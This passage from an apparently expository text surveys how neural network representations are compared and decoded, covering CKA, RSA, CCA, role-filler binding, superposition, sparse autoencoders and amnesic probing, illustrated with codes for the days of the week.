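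"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested measures of similarity between layers on ten image classifiers with the same architecture but different random initializations. For each layer in one network, the most similar layer in another should be the one at the same depth. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) identified that layer 99.3 per cent of the time, linear regression 45.4 per cent, and two versions of canonical correlation analysis (CCA) 10.6 and 1.4 per cent. In transformers, the gap largely disappeared and all the measures did reasonably well. A measure can pass this test by tracking a layer's position in the architecture, so success doesn't show that it tracks what the layer represents.

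### The day codes under four measures

| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, rank correlation of distances | −0.36 | undefined |
| Linear CKA | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| Squared Procrustes distance, clouds of equal size (0 to 2) | 1.52 | 0.85 |

All the measures score the two circles as very different, but their results for code C vary. RSA is undefined because code C's vectors are all the same distance apart, and a correlation needs variation. CCA gives a perfect score because a linear map can recover the circle from code C. CKA gives a score in between because code C, after centring, spreads its variance equally over six dimensions, and the circle occupies two of them.

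The score of 0.58 mostly reflects that both codes keep the seven days distinct, rather than partial resemblance to the week. Code B has exactly the same CKA with code C, and would have it with any other ordering of the days around a circle. Six sevenths of the numerator comes from the diagonal, where the calculation compares each day with itself.

The measures usually agree better on real data. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared people's brain activity with vision and language models and found that RSA and CKA scores correlated at 0.91 across brain regions. But CKA gave relatively higher scores to a later visual region and lower ones to early visual cortex. The paper attributes this difference to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant dimensions. A claim that one region matches a model better than another could therefore depend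 on the measure.

### From geometry to a readout

Let z be a list of labels, one for each of M inputs, and let w be a decoder's weights, so that its outputs are Xw. Harvey and colleagues choose the weights that maximise

(1/M) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀGw.

The first term rewards outputs that line up with the labels, and the second is a penalty. If G is a constant b times the identity matrix, the decoder pays for large weights. If G is XᵀX/M, it pays for large outputs, and the result is ordinary least squares. Adding the two penalties gives ridge regression, a standard way to fit a linear probe. At the maximum the gradient is zero, so

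w = (1/M) G⁻¹Xᵀz,

and the decoder's outputs are

Xw = K_X z, where K_X = (1/M) XG⁻¹Xᵀ.

K_X is a table of similarities between inputs, adjusted for the penalty. The output for Saturday is the sum of all seven days' labels, each multiplied by that day's adjusted similarity to Saturday. Once the researcher chooses the penalty, the geometry determines the readout for every possible property.

On code A, a least-squares decoder for the weekend gives 0.46 for Saturday and Sunday, 0.11 for Friday and Monday, and −0.32 or lower for the other days. Friday and Monday score higher than the other weekdays because they are next to the weekend on the circle. In code B, Tuesday lies between Saturday and Sunday, so it scores 0.36 while they score only 0.22. Code C separates the weekend from the weekdays completely, with 0.71 for each weekend day and −0.29 for each weekday.

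### From readouts back to geometry

Recovering the geometry from one readout is much harder. For the seven days, K_X is symmetric and its rows sum to zero, which leaves 21 free numbers. The weekend readout fixes only six of them, so many different arrangements give the same weekend outputs.

Readouts for enough properties do determine K_X. If the label is 1 for Monday and 0 for every other day, the outputs are the Monday column of K_X, and seven such labels give the whole table. A single score per property is also enough, provided it is available for every property. Let q(z) = zᵀK_X z, which measures how well the readout lines up with its target. Take the scores for a label that marks only input i, one that marks only input j, and one that marks both. Then

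K_ij = ½ [q(both) − q(i) − q(j)].

With the penalty on weights, the squared distance between two activation vectors is Mb(K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij). The scores for all properties, which fully describe what a decoder can read, therefore determine every distance between the vectors, and so their whole arrangement apart from rotations, reflections and shifts.

This depends on penalising the decoder for large weights. With least squares, K_X shows which targets a linear readout can reach but not how large its weights must be. If we stretch code A's circle into an ellipse, the distances change but the least-squares outputs do not. In the 768-unit example, multiplying the weekend unit's activation by ten leaves an unpenalised readout unchanged but makes a penalised readout a hundred times stronger.

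### CKA as average agreement

When decoders with the same kind of penalty read the same property from two systems, Harvey and colleagues measure the decoders' agreement by the dot product of their outputs, zᵀK_X K_Y z. Averaging this over many properties gives tr(K_X K_Y), assuming that the labels for different inputs are uncorrelated and have the same variance. If the penalty is on the decoders' weights, dividing this average by the square root of the product of the two systems' average agreements with themselves gives exactly linear CKA. A penalty on the outputs gives a form of CCA instead.

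Labelling each day yes or no by coin toss satisfies the assumption, so the CKA between two day codes is their normalised average agreement over all 128 such labellings, one of which is the weekend. Codes A and B have a CKA of 0.07, so their readouts of a typical random labelling have little in common.

The average can hide large differences between targets. Harvey and colleagues also calculate the agreement for the best and worst targets, given by the largest and smallest eigenvalues of ½(K_X K_Y + K_Y K_X). For least-squares readouts of codes A and B, these values are 0.22 and −0.11, on a scale where the best target for two copies of code A scores 1. The negative value means that the two readouts partly contradict each other for some targets.

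### The Procrustes bound

Procrustes distance is linked to decoding only by inequalities. Let D be the average squared difference between the two systems' readouts, and scale both systems so that the diagonals of K_X and K_Y each sum to 1. If P is the Procrustes distance between the activations after the same adjustment for the penalty, then

P⁴/R ≤ D ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/R.

R is the participation ratio of K_X − K_Y, defined as (Σ|λᵢ|)² / Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K_X − K_Y. It is roughly the number of directions the difference is spread over, and here it is at least 2.

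The right-hand inequality implies that two systems with nearly the same shape must have similar readouts on average. The converse holds only when R is small. If D is 0.02 and R is 2, the left-hand inequality limits P² to 0.2, so the shapes must be quite close. If R is 50, P² could be as large as 1, half its maximum. D sums squared differences, so many small differences add little to it, but together they can make the Procrustes distance large. Codes A and B have a D of about 0.93 and an R of about 4, so the bounds put P² between 1.48 and 1.93, and its actual value is 1.52.

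### Which targets count

Almost no real task has targets set independently at random for each input. Harvey and colleagues' more general formula for average agreement, tr(K_X K_z K_Y), lets the researcher specify a different mix of targets through K_z, the average of zzᵀ. Changing the targets can change the agreement between two codes even though their geometry stays the same. If only properties that rise and fall smoothly once a week matter, the normalised agreement between codes A and C rises from 0.58 to 1, and between A and B from 0.07 to 0.26. If only the weekend property matters, the figures are 0.81 and 0.13.

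CKA can also stay high when a layer loses the one property that matters. If we delete the weekend unit from the layer of 768 equally variable, uncorrelated units, the CKA between the old and new layers is above 0.999, but no probe can decode the weekend from the new layer. A researcher who cares about particular properties would do better to compare readouts of those properties directly, and Harvey and colleagues suggest their agreement score for this.

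Harvey and colleagues' mathematics also concerns numerical outputs, and they leave the extension to classifiers for later work. Most probing studies, however, report how often a classifier is right. A linear classifier can separate the weekend from the weekdays in both Code A and Code C, but the numerical readouts differ between the two codes, so equal accuracy does not imply equal geometry.

### Which inner product

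Distances and angles between activations depend on the choice of inner product, a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number. Researchers nearly always use the ordinary dot product. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) asked what justifies this choice. The linear representation hypothesis is that models represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space.

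A language model's last step takes the dot product of its final vector λ with a vector γ for each possible next word, then applies a softmax. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the probabilities do not change if we replace every γ with L(γ − γ₀) and λ with (L⁻¹)ᵀλ, where L is any invertible matrix and γ₀ any fixed vector. The new dot product is λᵀγ − λᵀγ₀, and the softmax cancels the second term because it is the same for every word. But L can turn a circle of vectors into a long ellipse, or make perpendicular directions nearly parallel, so we cannot tell from the model's outputs which geometry is right.

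Park and colleagues proposed a "causal inner product", which makes two concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. It let them build both probes and steering vectors (directions added to activations to change a model's output) from the same pairs of contrasting words. Their experiments with LLaMA-2 showed that the choice of inner product matters. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, an online critique, argues that the perpendicular directions this line of work reports appear almost everywhere, including where they should not. If so, finding them is weak evidence about how a model organises its concepts.

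Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain why relating probes to steering vectors requires an inner product. Suppose every activation vector is multiplied by an invertible matrix L. A steering vector, such as the difference between the average weekend and weekday vectors, is also multiplied by L, but a probe's weights must be multiplied by (L⁻¹)ᵀ to keep giving the same answers. Although the steering vector and the probe's weights have the same number of entries, the angle between them has no meaning until someone chooses an inner product.

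They also point out that the usual penalty on a probe's weights makes the result depend on that choice. The same applies to Harvey and colleagues' derivation. Their penalty is the same for a weight of a given size in every direction, which already assumes the ordinary dot product. CKA and penalised decoding agree because both use that dot product to measure activations, so their agreement is no evidence that it is the right measure.

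Whether this matters depends on where in the network the researcher looks. An attention head takes dot products between two sets of vectors, called queries and keys. In the basic design, transforming the queries by L and the keys by (L⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the whole model's behaviour unchanged. According to Yao and colleagues, claims about angles among the queries therefore describe only one way of writing down the model's parameters. The same transformation doesn't change the residual stream (the running vector that each layer reads and adds to), so it is no objection to measuring angles there. Kornblith and colleagues' point about training is another reason to consider the ordinary dot product. Even if the outputs don't single it out, it may reflect which properties are easy to learn by gradient descent.

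### One task, many geometries

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained recurrent networks on three simple tasks. For each task they planned 2,880 networks, with four architectures, two activation functions (the non-linear function each unit applies), and various sizes, regularisation strengths and random seeds. In one task, a network received occasional pulses of +1 or −1 on three channels and had to remember the latest pulse on each. All the networks learned this task with low error.

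The researchers compared the networks' geometry with SVCCA, a version of CCA that first discards low-variance directions. The networks clustered by architecture and activation function, and CKA gave similar clusters. In another task, adding up a noisy signal, a trained network could even score as more similar under SVCCA to an untrained network than to a trained one with a different activation function.

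The way the networks computed their answers was much more alike. For the memory task, the researchers searched for fixed points, the states in which a network stays put when no input arrives. A typical network had eight stable ones, one for each combination of three remembered values, and unstable ones between them that routed activity from one memory to another. The researchers drew these points and the routes between them as a graph, which was very similar across architectures. (They excluded networks with an unusual number of fixed points, fewer than 10 per cent, because their method could not compare them.)

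These results are compatible with the link between geometry and decoding. Each network produces its three outputs by a linear readout of its state, so every successful network must make those three targets linearly readable. When there are many states, three targets leave most of K_X unconstrained, and architecture and activation function can affect the rest. CKA and SVCCA summarise all of K_X, including the parts not used for the task, so a low score between two networks is poor evidence that they solve a task differently.

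A similar problem arises even when one network's activations linearly determine the other's. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two representations can match exactly in a weaker sense and still have imperfect ordinary linear CKA, because scaling or duplicating features changes how much each one counts toward the score. Once those differences are removed, the CKA is perfect.

### Similarity for a given reader

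*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* explicitly includes the decoder in its measure of similarity between two systems. Almudévar and Ortega choose a family of permitted maps, find the one that best predicts one system's activations from the other's, and record the share of variance it explains. They do this in both directions and keep the lower figure. Adding maps to the family can raise this score but never lower it.

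If the family contains all linear maps, the pair of codes A and B scores 0.07. Code C predicts code A completely, but code A predicts only a third of the variance in code C, so that pair scores 0.33. If the family also contains non-linear maps that can look up each day separately, every pair scores 1.

Almudévar and Ortega compared the similarity measures CKA, RSA and SVCCA with their own score for how well one representation maps onto another using only rotation, reflection and rescaling. Across layers of fully connected image classifiers, their score accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in CKA and 91 per cent in RSA, but only 65 per cent in SVCCA. They conclude that CKA and RSA work as proxies for what a fairly inflexible decoder could recover. They observed this correlation but did not prove that it must hold, and they did not test transformers.

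They also tested whether similar representations support similar behaviour by "stitching" networks. They fed one network's activations through a small trained map into the later layers of another, and compared the stitched network's accuracy with the second network's own. When the two representations were nearly identical under the permitted maps, the stitched network almost always performed nearly as well as the second network. But stitching also often worked when the representations were quite different, because it needs only task-relevant information.

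Geometric similarity under a limited family of maps is strong evidence that two systems make the same information available to decoders limited to those maps, while dissimilarity is only weak evidence that they don't. Allowing more maps until every pair of codes matches doesn't solve this, because any two sets of seven distinct vectors would then match, as in Newman's objection.

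## How distributed codes affect both standards

Code C gives each day its own coordinate, so a researcher can point to the unit that stands for Tuesday. Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart called this a local representation in a chapter of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). In a distributed code, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit contributes to many patterns. Trained networks mostly use distributed codes. Such codes make it harder to say which parts of an activation vector should resemble which parts of the world, and they limit how many properties a decoder can separate at once.

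### Units that take part in many patterns

Three units can distinguish seven days if each unit holds one binary digit of the day's number, from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday. The ones digit is then on for Monday, Wednesday, Friday and Sunday, the twos digit for Tuesday, Wednesday, Saturday and Sunday, and the fours digit from Thursday to Sunday. Hinton defines a distributed code as one in which each unit stands for a set of items, and the active units pick out an item as the intersection of their sets (quoted in Duede 2023, *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*). On Wednesday the ones and twos digits are on, but their sets share both Wednesday and Sunday, so a reader also has to notice that the fours digit is off.

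A linear probe can identify every day in this code, but the code does not resemble the week, since Monday and Friday differ in one digit while Wednesday and Thursday differ in all three. The code also fails when two days occur together. If a sentence mentions Monday and Tuesday and the network turns on the units for both, the result is the pattern for Wednesday. Code C avoids this problem because each day has its own unit.

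Duede, a philosopher of science, argues that distributed coding gives researchers no reason to assign contents to individual units. Saying that each unit stands for a set of contents assumes what needs to be shown. And if every unit helps compute every output, adding one training example, or just retraining the network, changes what each unit contributes to all of them. He concludes that trained networks are highly idealized models of their targets, and that most of a network's components have no interpretation of their own.

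He compares distribution to a Fourier transform, in which changing a signal at one point changes all the coefficients. The comparison supports his claim about units, but it also shows that the contents of units can be arbitrary even when the contents of patterns are not, which limits the claim's consequences for decoding. The inverse transform recovers the signal exactly, although no single coefficient stands for any one moment of it. Similarly, rotating code A's circle changes both coordinates of every day, but the days stay in calendar order, and a linear probe can still decode them once its weights are adjusted.

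### Constituents as patterns

Paul Smolensky argued in the 1980s that the constituents of a distributed representation are themselves patterns. In his best-known example, he subtracts the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup of coffee. The remainder represents coffee as it appears in a cup, with features such as brown liquid touching porcelain. Doing the same with a can of coffee and an empty can would leave a somewhat different pattern. The coffee constituent is therefore real enough to be useful, but its pattern varies with context.

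Smolensky later proposed a scheme in which the constituents are exact. A *filler* is a content, such as a word, and a *role* is a position in a structure, such as the subject of a sentence. Each has its own vector. To bind a filler f to a role r, we multiply every number in f by every number in r, and to represent the whole structure we add up the results:

h = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Let "actor" be (1, 1) and "chef" (1, −1), and let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). We combine a word with its role by multiplying each entry of the word vector by each entry of the role vector. For "the actor sees the chef", ignoring the verb, the actor as subject gives (1, 1, 1, 1) and the chef as object gives (1, −1, −1, 1), which sum to (2, 0, 0, 2). "The chef sees the actor" gives (2, 0, 0, −2). Adding only the word vectors would give (2, 0) for both sentences.

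A linear readout can recover the words. Averaging the first two numbers and then the last two gives the subject, which is (1, 1), the actor, for one sentence and (1, −1), the chef, for the other. Half the difference within each pair gives the object. In general, such a readout exists for every role as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

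This is awkward for any theory that requires the parts of a vehicle to match the parts of its target one to one, as O'Brien and Opie's does. If the parts are units, nothing in (2, 0, 0, 2) matches the actor. If patterns also count as parts, (1, 1, 1, 1) matches the actor as subject. But (2, 0, 0, 2) is also the sum of (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 2), which bind other fillers to other roles. The vector alone gives no reason to prefer either division, so we have to look at how the network encodes many sentences, or at the weights that read the vector.

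Binding also affects which sentence vectors resemble each other. The two sentences contain the same words, but their vectors are perpendicular. When the role vectors are perpendicular, as here, sentence vectors are similar only to the extent that similar words fill the same roles.

### Testing for bindings in trained networks

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested whether trained networks use codes of this form. They kept each network fixed and fitted filler vectors, role vectors, a matrix W and a constant b so that

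W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

came as close as possible to the network's activation vector for each input.

The first experiments used small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six symbols. The fitted formula explained about 94 per cent of the variance in the state that summarised each sequence. When the formula's output replaced this state, the rest of the network still produced the correct sequence 99.97 per cent of the time. Later experiments used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. The formula explained over 90 per cent of the variance in three models that produce sentence embeddings, and over 60 per cent in three language models, measured at the full stop.

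Each fitted formula was used to calculate the weights of a linear probe, so the probe needed no training. These calculated probes largely matched the accuracy of trained ones, and in some of the recurrent networks both kinds were less accurate at the same positions. Those networks still produced correct sequences from the fitted states, so their output stage evidently used information that linear probes could not fully recover.

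The formula also explains why additive analogies work. Changing "actor" to "linguist" in the subject position should add the same vector regardless of the rest of the sentence, because every other term cancels. In ModernBERT, a sentence-embedding model, these vector differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 across matching pairs of sentences. Analogies are less reliable outside such controlled examples. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, an older set of word vectors, solved 75 per cent of the analogies in one test but under 30 per cent in a larger one.

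A good fit is weaker evidence of binding than it seems. In their experiments on editing activations, Zhang and McCoy used 128 dimensions for fillers and four for roles. The sentences contain only 82 different fillers and three roles, so both sets of vectors can be linearly independent, and W can then map each word-and-role pair to any vector. A good fit therefore shows that the activation vector is close to a sum with one term per pair, but not that the terms for "actor" as subject and "actor" as object have anything in common.

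Zhang and McCoy suggest that probes for different positions draw on shared word representations, because their calculated probes reuse the same filler vectors. This is weak evidence, again because W can compensate for any difference. Their finding that the formula generalized to word-and-role pairs left out of the training data is more persuasive, since a list of unrelated vectors, one for each pair, could not do this. All these results come from inputs with a fixed structure, so they don't show how models handle sentences with nested clauses or several possible parses.

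### More features than dimensions

Role-filler binding keeps items apart by giving them separate roles. A network can also keep features apart when most of them are absent most of the time. Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied this in small networks that had to compress many features into a few dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were often active together, the networks represented only the most important ones. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was rarely active, the networks encoded more features than they had dimensions, which is called superposition.

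Suppose three features share a plane, with directions v₁, v₂ and v₃ of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. If the features have strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the activation vector is

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃.

The dot product of any two of the directions is −½, so reading out the first feature gives

v₁ · h = a₁ − ½(a₂ + a₃).

Each readout is the feature's own strength minus half the sum of the other two features' strengths. If every feature is absent (0) or present (1), the readouts are as follows.

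| Features present | Their readouts | Readouts of absent features |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0 |
| one | 1 | −0.5 |
| two | 0.5 | −1 |
| all three | 0 | – |

A threshold of 0.25 gives the right answer when at most two features are present. When all three are present, they cancel and the activation vector is zero, the same as when none are present, so even a more powerful decoder can't distinguish the two cases.

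How much this matters depends on how often the features occur together. If each is present 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three coincide about once in 8,000 inputs. If each is present half the time, they coincide once in eight, and a zero vector is equally likely to mean that none or all of the features are present. If a researcher tests a probe only on sentences that each contain one feature, the probe will score perfectly and the test will not reveal this failure.

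The kind of decoder matters when strengths can vary. With strengths of 1, 0.4 and 0, the readouts are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, so the threshold misses the weaker feature. But if at most two features are active, subtracting the lowest readout from all three and dividing by 1.5 recovers the strengths exactly. This decoder is non-linear because which readout is lowest depends on the strengths.

Features interfere less with each other in higher dimensions. If their directions are random, each active feature adds noise of typical size 1/√d to every other feature's readout, where d is the number of dimensions. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, forty other active features of strength 1 produce noise of about 0.1, so a threshold of 0.5 reliably separates present features from absent ones. With a thousand active features, the noise rises to about 0.5, and roughly one absent feature in six would appear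 present.

The equal angles come from packing three features into a plane. If the features were Monday, Tuesday and French text, Monday would be as far from Tuesday as from French text. Distances between combinations of features are even more misleading, because an input with all three features and an input with none differ as much as two inputs can, yet they have the same vector. Elhage and colleagues also found that their models usually represented features that tended to occur together in perpendicular directions, which reduced interference. An angle can therefore reflect how often features occur together rather than how alike they are.

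### Features that occupy little of the variance

Even without superposition, a network can represent some features much more strongly than others. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Andrew Lampinen, Stephanie Chan and Katherine Hermann trained networks to report several features of each input. They designed the tasks so that the features played matching roles in the computation. The networks learned all the features equally well, but simpler features and those learned earlier accounted for far more of the variance in the activations.

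Measures of geometric similarity can rank a network that has lost half the information far above one that has kept all of it. Suppose two independent properties, X and Y, each take the values 1 and −1 equally often. One network stores them as (3X, Y) and another as (X, 3Y). Linear probes decode both properties perfectly from both networks, but the networks' similarity under linear CKA, a measure based on dot products, is only 0.22. A network that stores X and has no information about Y scores 0.99 against the first network.

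A larger signal resists noise better, which matters in brains and possibly in some networks. But later layers can undo any rescaling, so a signal's size may reflect how training went more than what the network does with a feature.

*Representation Biases* (2025), by Lampinen and colleagues, applies this point to neuroscience and shows how such biases can distort conclusions from principal component analysis, regression and similarity analysis. It also describes an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The encrypted states need not be arranged like the quantities in the calculation, but the decrypted answer is correct. Nobody expects ordinary training to produce encryption, but the example shows that a process can be sensitive to relations among quantities even when the distances between its states don't reflect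 them.

### Can two networks share a concept?

If the contents of units are arbitrary, it is unclear how two networks with different units could represent the same thing. The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that concepts are positions in a network's activation space, and that nearby concepts are similar in meaning. At first he treated each axis as a property, so that a colour's position recorded how much of each property it had. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that positions are comparable only within the same space, and that two spaces are the same only if their dimensions mean the same thing. The theory therefore relied on the sameness of meaning that it was supposed to replace with similarity.

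Churchland then changed his account. According to Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, he held that a point's content depends on its position relative to the other points rather than on its coordinates. This version allows networks of different sizes to share concepts, provided there is a way to compare how their points are arranged.

A decade before neuroscientists adopted representational similarity analysis, Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, compared networks by correlating the distances between activation vectors in one with those in another. They tested the method on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Different networks received the samples in different numerical encodings, to model species with different senses.

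Networks trained on the same encoding had correlations above 0.87. In a second experiment, networks with three to ten hidden units had an average correlation of 0.93 with each other, but only 0.2 to 0.3 with the inputs. The hidden layers had evidently reorganized the samples in much the same way, whatever their size. In a fuller paper in 2000, Laakso and Cottrell compared only the rank order of the distances and again found close agreement.

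The evidence about different senses is weaker. Three of the encodings were based on the same light measurements and were already correlated at about 0.6 or more before training. The fourth, which numbered the samples in sequence, is the best test of whether different inputs lead to similar representations. In the second experiment, networks trained on a version of it correlated at only about 0.3 with those trained on light measurements. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the most likely reason.

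A correlation can also be high mostly because both networks group the samples correctly. Suppose two networks each represent five equally common colours as tight clusters but arrange the clusters independently. If the standard deviation of the distances between clusters is a fifth of their mean, the overall correlation will still be about 0.83, because samples of the same colour are close together in both networks. The high correlation therefore doesn't show whether both networks place purple closer to blue than to yellow.

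Townsend extended the method to explicitly compare relations between and within categories. Networks trained on colours consistently developed arrangements that matched human judgements. Networks trained to recognise faces did not always develop the same arrangement, and some arrangements did not match intuitive ideas of which faces are alike. Consistent arrangements were not always necessary for accurate recognition. Resemblance seems to appear when the task or the inputs favour it, but a network can classify well without it.

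### Fodor and Lepore's reply

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that Churchland had confused neural space, whose dimensions are neurons, with semantic space, whose dimensions are properties such as hardness or weight. A method for comparing brain states across different numbers of neurons might be useful, but we can't draw conclusions about meaning from it without a further argument that states with similar arrangements have similar contents.

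Fodor and Lepore illustrate the gap with the concept ROCK. Two people agree about how hard, heavy and dark rocks are, but one also thinks about how animate things are, and believes rocks are more animate than turtles. Their concepts match on the shared dimensions, yet it seems wrong to call them similar. The example counts against comparing only a shared part of two spaces, which Fodor and Lepore take to be Churchland's proposal. It is less effective against Laakso and Cottrell's method. If the test items included turtles and other animals, the person who thinks rocks are animate would place them closer to the animals, and the correlation between the two spaces would fall.

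Fodor and Lepore's demand for a further argument is harder to answer. Laakso and Cottrell compare the points that the same colour sample produces in two networks, so they know from the samples which points to match. They could not identify which cluster represents red from the distances alone. Churchland accepted that causal connections to the world help fix content. Fodor and Lepore then ask why those connections shouldn't fix the content of every concept, in which case relative position would not be needed to fix content.

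Relative position may still help explain how a system generalizes or which mistakes it makes, even if it doesn't determine what a state represents. For example, codes A and B can represent the same seven days even though the distances between the days differ in the two codes.

Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similarity could replace sameness in explaining behaviour. A landscape with a tiger may closely resemble one without, but an animal has to tell them apart. Like Goodman, they insist that the respect in which two things are similar matters.

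### Sparse autoencoders and feature splitting

Fodor and Lepore had also asked what determines the choice of semantic dimensions. Why locate apples in a space of colours, for example, rather than red in a space of fruits? A sparse autoencoder offers an answer that doesn't depend on a researcher's list of properties. It is a small network trained on another network's activations. It computes

z = ReLU(Eh + c),

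where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and then reconstructs h as a weighted sum of directions, one for each entry in z. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active entries, and z usually has many more entries than h. In the three-feature example, the rows of E could be the three directions, and c could be −0.25 for each, which is the threshold that separates them.

This method has found features that people can name. Lee and colleagues cite the best-known case, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers increased the feature's activation, the model wrote about the bridge. If every network had one natural dictionary of such features, researchers could compare networks feature by feature and ignore their individual units.

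The features in a dictionary depend on its size, however. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic found that a feature in a small dictionary often split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. A feature for the weekend might become separate features for Saturday and Sunday. Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that the features in larger dictionaries are not necessarily indivisible. When they trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions in a dictionary, a feature for Einstein broke down into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

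The features a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on its random starting point. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared dictionaries of about 131,000 features, trained from different random seeds on one layer of Llama 3 8B. Only about 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds. The others may still describe the activations usefully, but they can't all be *the* dimensions of the model's semantic space.

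Zhang and McCoy could check dictionaries against a known answer because their sentences had a fixed structure. They treated each combination of word and role as one concept, and scored how reliably a feature responded more strongly when its concept was present than when it was absent. For ModernBERT, an ordinary sparse autoencoder explained 98.0 per cent of the variance, but its features scored 72.5 per cent. An autoencoder trained with concept labels explained slightly less variance, 96.8 per cent, but its features scored 99.99 per cent. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that the features match the concepts a researcher has in mind. The gap was much smaller for GPT-OSS-20B, where the ordinary autoencoder scored 97.9 per cent.

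They also built dictionaries directly from their filler-role formula, without training an autoencoder. These dictionaries explained 96 per cent of the variance on average, and their features scored between 94.9 and 99.98 per cent. Such a dictionary has separate entries for "actor" as subject and "actor" as object. The list of active entries does not show that both entries involve the same word, although the formula that generated them does.

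Relations among the days can disappear from the list in the same way. A dictionary with one entry per day can turn both code A and code B into the seven separate coordinates of code C. The calendar order in code A then remains only in the angles between the dictionary's directions, so a researcher who reads only the active entries will not see it.

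## Testing whether the network uses what a decoder reads

Suppose a small network decides whether a sentence is a question, and its last layer has two units. The first unit is 2 if the sentence mentions a weekend day and −2 if it mentions a weekday. The second is 1 for a question and −1 for a statement. The network computes

y = 0 × h₁ + 1 × h₂

and answers "question" if y is above zero. A linear probe on the first unit identifies weekend sentences perfectly. If all four combinations are equally common, the day also accounts for four fifths of the variance in the layer, so it dominates the geometry too. But the network multiplies the first unit by zero, so the day never affects its answer.

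Anyone can see this by looking at two weights. In a large network, the computation after a given layer is too complicated to read from the weights, so researchers rely on interventions.

### Removing a property

To remove a direction w of length 1 from an activation vector h, we subtract the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (w · h)w.

Removing one direction is rarely enough, because a new probe can often find the property along another. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear probe, removes the directions the probe uses, and trains a new probe on what remains. It repeats this until the probe is barely more accurate than always guessing the most common label. In amnesic probing, researchers then feed the altered vectors into the rest of the network and measure how much worse the network does at its usual task.

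In the two-unit network, removing the first unit changes no answers, which is the right result because the network doesn't use that unit. But suppose half the sentences mention the weekend, and 80 per cent of those are questions, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. After INLP removes the first unit, a probe can still use the second to guess with 80 per cent accuracy whether a sentence mentions the weekend, so INLP removes that unit too. The network can then no longer recognise questions, which makes it look as if it had relied on the mention of the weekend.

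Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used two controls to guard against such mistakes. One removes the same number of random directions, to measure how much damage a removal of that size does. The other gives the network the correct labels for the removed property and retrains its final step. If performance does not recover, INLP must have removed something besides the property. In the example, a network given the day again could still identify questions only 80 per cent of the time, which would reveal the error.

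They applied the method to BERT, whose activation vectors have 768 dimensions. When the input included the word to be predicted, BERT predicted it correctly from its final layer about 94 per cent of the time.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (most common label), % | Directions removed | Words predicted after removal, % | After random removal, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
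| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could find the start and end of phrases quite well, but removing this information did not hurt the network's performance. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered performance by 32 points, compared with fewer than five for removing random directions. Probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect of removal across the six properties, although with so few properties only a very strong correlation would have been detectable.

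The result for grammatical relations is less convincing. INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did almost as much damage. When BERT had to predict a hidden word from its context, both kinds of removal reduced accuracy to 4.7 per cent. By Elazar and colleagues' rule, this gives no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations to predict hidden words.

Hiding the word also changed the result for phrase boundaries. Removing information about phrase starts lowered performance by 0.8 points, and removing information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, while random removal lowered it by less than half a point. BERT apparently makes slight use of phrase boundaries when it has to predict a hidden word, and none at the final layer when it can copy the word. A claim that a network does not use some property therefore needs to specify the task and the layer. With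 hidden words, removing part of speech lowered performance most around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes read it accurately only towards the last layers.

INLP removes only information that a linear probe can find, and later layers can sometimes rebuild what it removed. When the researchers removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers scored only about 6 to 13 points lower. The network may therefore use a property even if removing it has little effect on the output, because later layers may have recovered it.

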